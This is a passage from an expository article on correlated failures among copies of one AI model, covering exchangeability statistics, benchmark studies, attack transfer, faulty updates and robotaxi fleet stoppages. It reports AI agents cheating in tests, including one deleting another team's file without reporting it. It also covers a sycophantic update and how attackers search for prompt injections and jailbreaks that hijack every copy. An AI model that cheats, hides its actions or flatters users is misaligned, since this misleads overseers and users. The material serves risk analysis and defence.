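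The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a related distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second is less certain because another set of questions might have been harder. Similarly, an operator may know the failure rates of the fifty deployments already running but be much less sure about the failure rate of a fifty-first.

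The NIST researchers tested 22 models and separated the variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, compares two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set is about simple tables and the other is about whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table questions were more consistent when the same question was repeated, but varied more between questions. A developer who saw only the average would miss that two runs on the same question are more likely to fail together on the tables.

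Pooling can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested whether an effect was negligible in nine parts of an evaluation. When the parts were analysed separately, the effect was clearly negligible in six and the result was undecided in three. After pooling, the effect was clearly negligible in all nine, and the noisiest estimates had moved furthest towards the group average. That is reasonable if the nine parts are exchangeable, but pooling would also have pulled an unusual part with little data towards the others. The result also depends on including the right levels in the model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) presents its own first model, which was wrongly specified, as a warning.

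The units in these analyses are mostly tasks, questions, languages and benchmarks. To settle how far copies of one model are interchangeable, an operator would need to do the same kind of analysis on records from real work, with deployments as the units. Benchmark results may be a poor guide to those records. *NIST benchmark reliability*, which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 leading models, notes that a growing number of field reports describe a gap between benchmark scores and results in use.

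### Fleets of limited size

In a finite fleet, exchangeable outcomes can be negatively correlated, which is impossible in an infinite exchangeable sequence. Cards dealt from a pack are exchangeable, but if the first is an ace, the chance that the second is an ace falls from 7.7% to 5.9%.

The same can happen with copies. Suppose a router sends one corrupted document to one of three copies at random, and only that copy fails. The outcomes are exchangeable, and each copy fails with probability 1/3, but no two fail together. No mixing distribution can produce this pattern, because E[p²] would have to be zero while E[p] was 1/3.

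The possible negative correlation shrinks as the fleet grows. If each of n outcomes has variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures is

nσ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A variance cannot be negative, so ρ is at least −1/(n − 1). This minimum is −0.5 for three copies and about −0.001 for a thousand. The router example reaches the minimum for three copies.

The statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman published bounds in 1980 on how far a finite exchangeable sequence can be from de Finetti's formula. One of them follows from the urn argument. Choose k copies from an exchangeable fleet of N, and suppose that s of the N fail. The k outcomes are like draws from an urn without replacement. If we put each ball back before the next draw, the outcomes would be independent with p = s/N. The two procedures give different results only if we draw the same ball twice,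 which happens with probability at most

k(k − 1) / (2N)

So de Finetti's formula is wrong by no more than this amount for any event that involves only those k copies. For three copies from a fleet of a thousand, the bound is 0.003.

An error of 0.003 hardly matters for an any-fail probability of 30%, but it is enormous beside an all-fail probability of one in a million. There an exact calculation is better. If exactly ten of a thousand copies are going to fail, three chosen at random all fail with probability

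(10 × 9 × 8) / (1,000 × 999 × 998) ≈ 0.00000072

which is 28% below the product rule's one in a million.

N can also be much larger than the number of copies now running, since an operator can always start more. If the assessor regards ten working copies as interchangeable with a million others that could do the same work, the bound for those ten is 0.000045. The router example can't be extended like this, because adding even a fourth copy interchangeable with the other three would mean the correlation could not be below −1/3.

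## What tests show about failing on the same inputs

An operator can always start more copies, so the simplest way to test whether they fail together is to ask one model the same question many times, each time from a fresh start. As in majority votes, each run represents a copy given the same input.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured error correlations on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The errors in repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. If each answer were wrong 15% of the time and errors were independent, the chance of a second wrong answer after a first would still be 15%. With Chen's correlations, that chance is 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 83% for a second run of the same model and 51% for a different model.

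### How slowly extra runs help

Under the product rule, the chance that every copy is wrong shrinks exponentially as copies are added. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using earlier data on Pythia, a family of small, old models. The models had attempted each of 128 competition maths problems many times.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the failure rate on any single problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability s, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. Averaged over all the problems, the failure rate fell far more slowly, as a *power law* proportional to k⁻ᵇ for some constant b. The average falls more slowly because s varies from problem to problem. After a few attempts, most of the remaining failures come from problems that the model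 almost never solves, and more attempts do little for those. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law when the density of problems near s = 0 is proportional to sᵇ⁻¹, and, under mild conditions, only then.

The check on single problems may be weaker than it looks. The usual estimate of the chance that k attempts all fail uses only the total number of successes on the problem, and it gives a nearly exponential curve for almost any data. A better reason to believe runs are independent given the question is that each starts afresh and makes its own random draws.

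To estimate the spread of success rates, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a beta distribution, the kind that Luettgau and colleagues used, directly to the number of successes on each question, even if some questions had more attempts than others. For example, take a beta distribution of error rates with a mean of 10% and a concentration of 1, so that the model gets most questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The chance that k copies are all wrong on one randomly chosen question is then

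(0.1 / 1) × (1.1 / 2) × (2.1 / 3) × … × ((k − 0.9) / k)

| Copies given the same question | All wrong, with this spread of error rates | All wrong, by the product rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.3% | one in ten billion |
| 100 | 0.17% | one in 10¹⁰⁰ |

For large k, this is a power law with exponent 0.9, so doubling the number of copies cuts the chance of a shared failure by a little less than half.

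If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, a thousand attempts will probably all fail, and the problem will look impossible. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the share of problems with no successes, but the data cannot show how much of that share is very hard and how much is impossible. With enough copies, that division determines the probability that every copy fails.

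Attacks showed a similar pattern in data where people repeatedly tried to make models comply with 159 harmful prompts. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Attackers eventually succeeded against it on every prompt, so no group of very resistant prompts slowed the decline in the average, and its chance of withstanding all the attempts fell faster than a power law. When all the copies in a series system face the same prompt, the product rule is too pessimistic if some prompts are more resistant than others.

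### Why identical requests get different answers

Runs of one model differ mainly because of random draws. An operator can turn these off by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always choose the most probable word.

Even then, identical requests can get different answers. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if we add from left to right, but to 101 if we add the two small numbers first. Servers handle requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can affect the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

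Rounding can therefore make copies with identical weights and settings give different answers, but it offers little protection because it mostly changes answers that were already close calls. Small changes to the input can have larger effects. Ghanem cites an experiment in which GPT-4 judged whether pieces of code were vulnerable to attack. Trivial renaming flipped its verdict in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions flipped it in about one in four. So copies given slightly different inputs can disagree, but a flipped verdict may just as well be a new mistake as a correction.

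### Does the propensity belong to the model?

In the two-stage argument, copies share a failure propensity. It would be odd to attribute that propensity to the weights if failure depended far more on the task than on the model. One way to compare the two influences is to give many models the same tasks.

The security startup Gray Swan did this for cheating, such as tampering with a test instead of solving the problem. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. The testers ran each variant of a scenario five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

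InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios cannot explain the gap, because they were the same for every model. The developer doesn't explain it either, because Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs.

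Suppose a customer uses one of the two models at the ends of this range, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. Two copies then work on separate tasks like those in the test. Each cheats with probability 31.8%, so the product rule gives a 10.1% chance that both cheat. The real chance is

½ × 0.008² + ½ × 0.628² = 19.7%

If one copy cheats, the customer can be almost 99% sure that the model is Gemini 3.8 Flash, and should raise the probability that the other copy cheats to 62%. The reasoning is the same as for the coin of unknown bias, but it uses measured rates instead of invented ones.

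A customer who knows the model already knows most of this, but the averages don't show how the cheating is spread over the scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could mean that it cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. Two copies facing the same randomly chosen scenario would then both cheat with probability 0.2² / 25 = 0.16%, 25 times the product rule's figure. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the product rule gives 39%, and the probability that both copies cheat could not exceed 62.8% however the cheating was spread. The product rule's relative error can therefore be largest for models that seldom fail.

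### Programs from one model and from several

Software written by AI allows a direct comparison between runs of one model and runs of different models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 224 programming problems. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of five languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 further tests per problem.

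In simulations, majority voting among three programs from one model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. With three programs from at least two models, it achieved 44%. With five programs, the figures were 24% and 44%. For all twelve models, adding programs from other models improved the vote more than adding further programs from the same model.

Rewording the prompt made little difference. The three prompts asked for a plain solution, step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional approach. Votes among programs from different prompts achieved 44% of the possible improvement, compared with 41% for programs from a single prompt. Changing the programming language helped slightly more. This is some evidence against the idea that operators can make copies fail separately by varying their instructions, although a prompt written to avoid a particular known mistake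 might do better.

The comparison with independence doesn't account for some tests being harder than others. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, Nogueira and colleagues expect them to share F₁F₂/T failures, so two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share 1.2. But if the same six tests are hard for everyone, the programs may share all six even if their authors have nothing else in common. The researchers reduced this problem by analysing ordinary tests separately from tests of extreme inputs, and still found more shared failures than expected in both groups. Some differences in difficulty surely remain within each group.

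This weakness hardly matters to an operator whose copies all receive the same input, because difficult inputs are one reason the copies fail together. For judging what the shared weights add, where the weakness does matter, the gap between 27% and 44% is better evidence than either figure alone because both use the same baseline.

Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand and also found that failures that looked different often had the same cause. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the grid's values were arranged. An operator who counts only identical failures would miss this kind of dependence.

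Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, whereas 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake of using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, as the specification required. The two circles differ when the points form an obtuse triangle.

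Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. Most of those trios are weak evidence for diversity, because 27 of the 48 programs never failed on their own, and a trio with at least two of them could not fail. Such trios account for 10,296 of the 11,844. Of the 7,000 trios that could have failed, only 22% never did.

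Each program in this experiment came from a single run of its combination. The results therefore show that different models can make the same mistake, but not how often one model would repeat it.

### Errors shared by different models

The largest studies of joint error also compare different models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (71 models) and 42% on the other (349 models). Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed.

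These percentages cover only cases in which both models were wrong, so they don't show how often that happened. They matter most for majority votes, where wrong answers do more harm when they match.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. An operator who bought one from each company for diversity might have ended up with something close to two copies of the same model.

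Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring an all-fail probability in a simulation of hiring. Each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers chose independently, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. In the simulation, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of them were presumably unsuitable, and 20 careful human recruiters might also have rejected them all, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to shared error.

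Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied which pairs of models share wrong answers. They ran 38 models five times on each question from ten benchmark families. This gives up to 25 pairings of runs per question for each pair of models, so they could measure how often two models' answers coincide while allowing for each model's answers to vary between runs.

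They then tried to predict these coincidences from unrelated text. If a compression program can shrink two models' responses to the same prompt much further together than separately, the responses probably have a similar structure. After allowing for length, character frequencies, meaning and accuracy, pairs whose responses were less alike in this sense shared fewer wrong answers. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22, but it was negative on all ten families. Groups of five models chosen for this kind of diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar accuracy.

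Copies of one model are at the far end of this scale, because the same process generates all their responses. The trend suggests they should share more errors than any pair of different models, but Tieman and Markou's main analysis doesn't measure this. Their design would allow it, since five runs of one model on a question give ten pairs to compare.

Forecasting provides weaker evidence than its headline figures suggest. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

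However, Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. The same outcome therefore enters both errors, which makes them correlated even if the forecasters have nothing in common. Suppose that half of the events happen, and that two forecasters pick their probabilities independently of each other and of the outcomes, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 and that of each forecast is 0.04, so the correlation between the errors is

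0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

which is higher than any that Spiro found. The models may well share biases (all three overestimated how often events would happen), but the correlations alone are not good evidence of it.

### From different models to copies

Different models answering the same question face the same difficulty and were probably trained on much of the same text. Copies also share their weights, so they probably fail together at least as often as different models do. The earlier inequality for mixed pairs of models extends to larger groups.

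Let p₁(x) to pₙ(x) be the failure propensities of n different models on question x. If each model answers once, they all fail with probability p₁(x) × … × pₙ(x). A product of n numbers between 0 and 1 is never greater than the average of their nth powers:

p₁(x) … pₙ(x) ≤ (p₁(x)ⁿ + … + pₙ(x)ⁿ) / n

Each term on the right is the chance that n copies of one model all fail on x. If three models have failure propensities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, all three fail with probability 0.08, while three copies of a model picked at random from them all fail with probability 0.215. The inequality still holds when we average over questions, so the all-fail rate for a group of different models is a lower limit on the all-fail rate for the same number of copies of one model, averaged over the models in the group.

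This supports inferring something about copies from the studies of different models, but it can't replace measuring copies. The limit applies to the average over the models, so copies of an unusually accurate one may do better. It also doesn't show how far above the limit the copies are, and it doesn't apply to Kim and colleagues' agreement rates, which are conditional on both models being wrong.

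*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) draws a theoretical distinction between two reasons a model may misjudge a case. The training data may contain nothing like the case, so that several models trained on the same data all misjudge it, and only more data will help. Or the data may be good enough, but training may go wrong for some of its random choices. Training again with new random choices helps with this second kind of error, so different models can avoid it but copies of one model can't.

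Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group of qualified people with an unusual background. A random training set of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing nobody from the group, in which case every model trained on it may reject the whole group. With 5,000 applicants, the chance falls to 0.7%.

Cohen and colleagues consider separately trained models. Copies of one model come from a single training run, so they share the mistakes caused by unlucky random choices in that run as well as those caused by gaps in its data. Another model trained on the same data might avoid the mistakes caused by the random choices.

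### Questions that defeat every model

Chen's main result covers 67 models from 21 providers, including several of the strongest available in June 2026. All 67 had answers to 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and there were 17 questions (5.2%) that every model got wrong. Chen points out that a system that picks one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by choosing a model for each question, therefore cannot get more than 94.8% of these questions right.

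By the inequality above, if we picked one of the 67 models at random and ran 67 copies of it, all the copies would also be wrong at once on at least about 5.2% of such questions, on average.

Chen then calculated the all-wrong rate that pairwise correlations would have predicted. Each model has a hidden score on each question, and its answer is wrong if the score falls below a cut-off. The scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and are correlated between models, because a hard question lowers all of them. This is a *Gaussian copula*, a standard way to join separate probabilities into a joint distribution. Chen chose the cut-offs to match each model's error rate and the correlations to match how often each pair was wrong together. This gave an all-wrong rate of 2.3%, less than half the observed rate. A simpler version with one common factor behind all the scores gave 2.1%.

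The formula should use the correlation between hidden scores, which averaged 0.78. The ordinary correlation between right and wrong answers was only 0.53, and an earlier version of Chen's analysis used it by mistake. This made the observed rate look 32 times too high instead of about 2.5 times.

Chen had fitted the calculation to pairs of models, so its predictions matched the observations for pairs. In larger random groups, the gap between prediction and observation widened steadily with the number of models, reaching the factor of 2.5 for all 67.

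Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only 17 questions, because the 95% confidence interval for the all-wrong rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1% and the 90% interval for the factor of 2.5 runs from 1.7 to 3.4. Faulty grading is a more serious concern. A rate of 2.3% corresponds to between seven and eight questions, so the entire excess could come from nine or ten questions where the answer key was wrong or the automatic grader could not recognize the form of a correct answer. The best model scored only 83.6%, although leading models had exceeded 95% on MATH-500 by early 2025. Chen had already replaced one grader that misread long answers and had lowered one model's score by 26 percentage points. A grader that rejects a right answer from every model is a common cause, but we would learn nothing about the models from it.

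Results from other tests make it less likely that grading alone explains the shared failures. On a harder set of maths problems, all 67 models got the same 13 of 298 wrong. On programming problems, which Chen graded by running the code, 18 models all failed on the same 5 of 63, about three times as many as predicted. These numbers are also small, and the maths sets are closely related.

How often every model fails on the same question also depends on the question's format. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 models tested got wrong. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and had models write their own answers, every model got the same ten wrong. Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, they would all be wrong on only about one question in three million, so one right answer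 among 52 is little evidence that any model knew it. Copies that write code or reports have no options to guess from, so multiple-choice tests could make their shared failures look much rarer than they are.

### What pairwise correlations cannot show

Chen also gives a mathematical reason why correlations between pairs can't determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three copies each fail half the time, and that any two of them fail together a quarter of the time, so that every pair is independent. At least three joint distributions fit this description:

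- If all eight patterns of failure and success are equally likely, all three copies fail with probability 1/8.
- If exactly one copy fails or all three do, and these four patterns are equally likely, all three fail with probability 1/4.
- If no copy fails or exactly two do, again with four equally likely patterns, all three never fail together.

Someone who studied only pairs could not tell these cases apart. All three are exchangeable.

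In a very large exchangeable fleet, if pairs failed independently, only the case with eight equally likely patterns would be possible. But when pairs are correlated, as Chen found, the same difficulty arises in fleets of any size. Suppose copies fail on 10% of inputs and any two fail together on 2%. One mixing distribution gives each copy a failure probability of p = 0.2 on half of the inputs and p = 0 on the rest. Another gives p = 1 on one input in 82 and p of about 0.089 on the others. Both have a mean of 0.1 and E[p²] = 0.02, so they imply the same correlation between pairs.

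| Copies given the same input | All fail, if p is 0.2 or 0 | All fail, if p is 1 or 0.089 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 10 | one in 20 million | 1.2% |

With ten copies, the answers differ by a factor of more than 200,000, although no study of pairs could distinguish them.

Chen also tried a *Clayton copula*, an exchangeable formula that allows extreme outcomes to cluster more strongly than the Gaussian one does. Fitted to the average rate at which pairs of models failed together, it predicted that all 67 would be wrong on the same 2.6% of questions, still only half the observed 5.2%.

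The Clayton copula's failure on this test doesn't rule out exchangeability, because the copula is only one family of exchangeable distributions. A single parameter controls how strongly its outcomes depend on each other. Chen fitted that parameter to pairs, which left no other parameter to adjust for questions that every model fails. De Finetti's theorem has no such restriction, because its mixing distribution can put any amount of weight on p = 1.

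Chen's explanation is the beta-factor model with questions in place of periods. In it, some questions are too hard for every model, and on the rest the models make errors independently.

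## When an attack, an update or an event reaches many copies

Deployed copies usually work on separate tasks, so they rarely get the same hard question by chance. But an attacker can send one input to every copy, a developer can change every copy overnight, and a power cut can put a whole fleet in the same situation.

### Attacks found on one copy

If an attack makes one copy reveal a confidential file 90% of the time, it will work equally often on every other copy with the same instructions and settings. If an attempt fails by chance, the attacker can try again. An attack that works half the time has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on each copy.

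Failure rates on random inputs understate the risk from an attacker who chooses the inputs. When inputs arrive at random, one copy fails with a probability equal to the average of p(x). If an attacker can find the worst input, that probability rises to the maximum of p(x). The model in the earlier example misses 1% of spreadsheet mistakes overall but half of the subtle ones. Someone who plants a subtle mistake has a 50% chance of getting it past one copy and a 12.5% chance of getting it past three. A randomly chosen mistake has a 0.25% chance of getting past three.

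Attackers don't need to understand the model to find such an input. They can try many on one copy and keep whatever works. If attack x works with probability p(x), and the average over all the attacks they try is m, then an attack that has worked once will work on a second copy with average probability

E[p(X)²] / E[p(X)] = m + Var(p(X)) / m

Suppose m, the average success rate of an attack, is 0.5%. If every attack works 0.5% of the time, an attack that succeeded on one copy still has only a 0.5% chance of succeeding on the next. If one attack in 200 always works and the others never do, an attack that succeeded on one copy will succeed on every other copy. An attacker then needs only about 200 attempts to find an attack that works on the whole fleet. If the developer has published the weights, the attacker can search on a private copy, where the operator can't see the failed attempts.

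Success rates of this size are realistic. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to take control of AI agents through material the agents read during their work, such as emails. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so giving copies different jobs may not protect them. However, participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer between models. Dziemian and colleagues also collected 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, but on none of the closed models.

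*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that most attacks in an earlier competition suited only one task and one model, but a significant minority worked on others with minimal changes.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measures how often an attack that works on one model also works on others. When an attack hijacked GPT-5 on a task, it also hijacked other models on that task 82.5% of the time on average. For attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model, the average was 39.1%. These rates partly depend on how robust the second model is, since an attack that defeats a robust model will usually defeat a weak one. Copies of one model are equally robust, so neither figure applies to them directly.

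Whether an attack works on several models also depends on how similar they are. *Jailbreaks* are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compares 20 open-weight models by the patterns of numbers they compute internally while reading a prompt. Jailbreaks sometimes transferred between dissimilar models, but no pair of very similar models showed poor transfer. None of the pairs had identical weights, so applying the result to copies is an extrapolation, though a short one, since copies with the same weights are as similar as two models can be.

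Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure the weakness that a pool of models shares. They take the smallest number of distinct inputs that together defeat a chosen share of the models and divide it by the size of the pool. If one input defeats all 20 models in a pool, the measure is 0.05, and if each model needs its own input, it is 1. Testing the models one at a time would give the same result in both cases. The measure takes its lowest possible value for identical copies without random draws.

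Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took 20 varied programs that recognize handwritten digits and trained them further on labels from a single "teacher" model. The number of inputs needed to defeat 85% of the programs fell substantially, while the success rate of attacks on individual programs hardly changed. This number was also lower for language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus than for the same models before that training. Their search gives only an upper bound, so fewer inputs might be enough. An operator who buys several models for diversity could therefore lose some of that diversity when the developers train on the same teacher's answers, and testing each model separately might not reveal the loss.

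### Faulty updates and faulty servers

Shared weights also help defenders, because a developer who learns of an attack can protect every copy with one change. But an update can spread a new fault to all of them.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of OpenAI's first statement.

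OpenAI thinks several changes were responsible, though each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

The propensity to flatter rose in all the copies at once, though not every conversation went wrong. One user's experience was therefore evidence about what others would see, as in the shared-propensity case of the two-stage argument.

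A fault that every copy shares should be easy to find by testing a few. If an update makes each copy fail on 20% of tasks, 20 tasks on one copy will include at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 98.8%. OpenAI tried its update on a small number of users first, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. OpenAI could reasonably expect other users to react as the first ones had, but it was wrong to rely on a trial that measured approval and could not detect excessive flattery.

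The faults in Claude in August and September 2025 affected only some requests. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic attributes them to three infrastructure bugs and says it runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. The Decoder reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses too often.

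One bug degraded "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, according to a company statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). The bug, a routing error, affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.

Copies with the same weights had different failure rates on different servers, which counts against treating all copies alike. An engineer who could see the routing had good reason not to treat the requests as exchangeable, but a customer without that information had no way to tell them apart.

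Routing also determined how much repeating a request could protect a customer. If a customer had sent a request three times during the worst hour, the probability that all three hit the bug would have been 0.16³, or 0.4%, if the system routed each one separately, and 16% if it routed them all the same way.

Using a second model from the same company would not necessarily have helped. Another bug affected Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 at the same time, and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) lists Opus 3 as affected too. These models have different weights, so the shared cause was in the systems that ran them.

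OpenAI recognized its problem within three days, while the longest of Anthropic's problems lasted about a month. Faults that affect a minority of requests are probably harder to notice, though two cases can't establish a rule. Anthropic's faults looked at first like normal variation in performance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The symptoms also varied with the platform and the model, which made the causes hard to identify.

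### Fleets that stopped together

Some of the clearest records of copies stopping together come from robotaxis, because a stopped car is easy to see. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, the city's largest robotaxi operator, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

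In a filing with California's regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 vehicles that had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. That is an average of about 1.9 stops per vehicle, but the filing doesn't give the number of different vehicles that stopped. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority later wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, apparently counting stops as vehicles.

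*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, a rough baseline for a normal day. A quarter of the 42 reports mentioned more than one car. A stopped Waymo delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes.

The backlog may explain why the trouble began hours after the first lights failed. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour and the remote workers can answer 1,000 requests an hour, so nobody waits long. If each car starts asking twice an hour, 600 unanswered requests build up in the first hour, and the next car to ask waits 36 minutes. Each car's chance of getting stuck then depends on how often the others ask, and the shared-propensity model leaves out that dependence.

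Some of the stopped robotaxis also blocked others, according to Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. It adds that clearing such a jam may be difficult if the operator treats each vehicle "as independent rather than as part of a broader system".

A Waymo director told a hearing that the company can now notify its whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars don't need to ask for help at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). That should prevent the same backlog, but a mistaken message would now reach every car too.

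A larger simultaneous stop followed in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. It affected at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, according to a traffic officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety rule that made them stop where they were. Some stopped on major ring roads, where other vehicles rear-ended them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours.

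Baidu had still not disclosed the cause in September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that service had resumed in parts of the city. If the explanation about the cloud platform is right, each car followed its safety rule as intended. Stopping after losing the connection may be sensible for one car, but it is dangerous when a hundred cars do it on main roads. A draft national standard completed in June would require cars to handle a lost connection on their own. By then, China had suspended new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

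A third case is weaker evidence. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of battery, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Waymo blamed congestion, which presumably delayed human drivers as well.

No one has shown that a fault in the weights caused any of these three stoppages. Cars with well-trained models could still stop together because they shared a rule, a queue for human help or a network connection. Testing the driving model alone, even on a very large number of random journeys, would probably miss such causes.

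### How insurers treat shared losses

Dependence between failures makes their number vary more from year to year, without changing the expected number. Insurers have to hold enough money for the bad years. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes faults that affect one company's model, which average out over many companies, from faults in a model they all use, which do not.

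Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million through an AI failure. The expected total is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $3 million. Now suppose a tenth of each company's risk comes from a fault in a model they all use, as in the beta-factor model. The expected total is still $10 million, but the standard deviation is about $31 million, and a loss of $1 billion occurs on average once in a thousand years.

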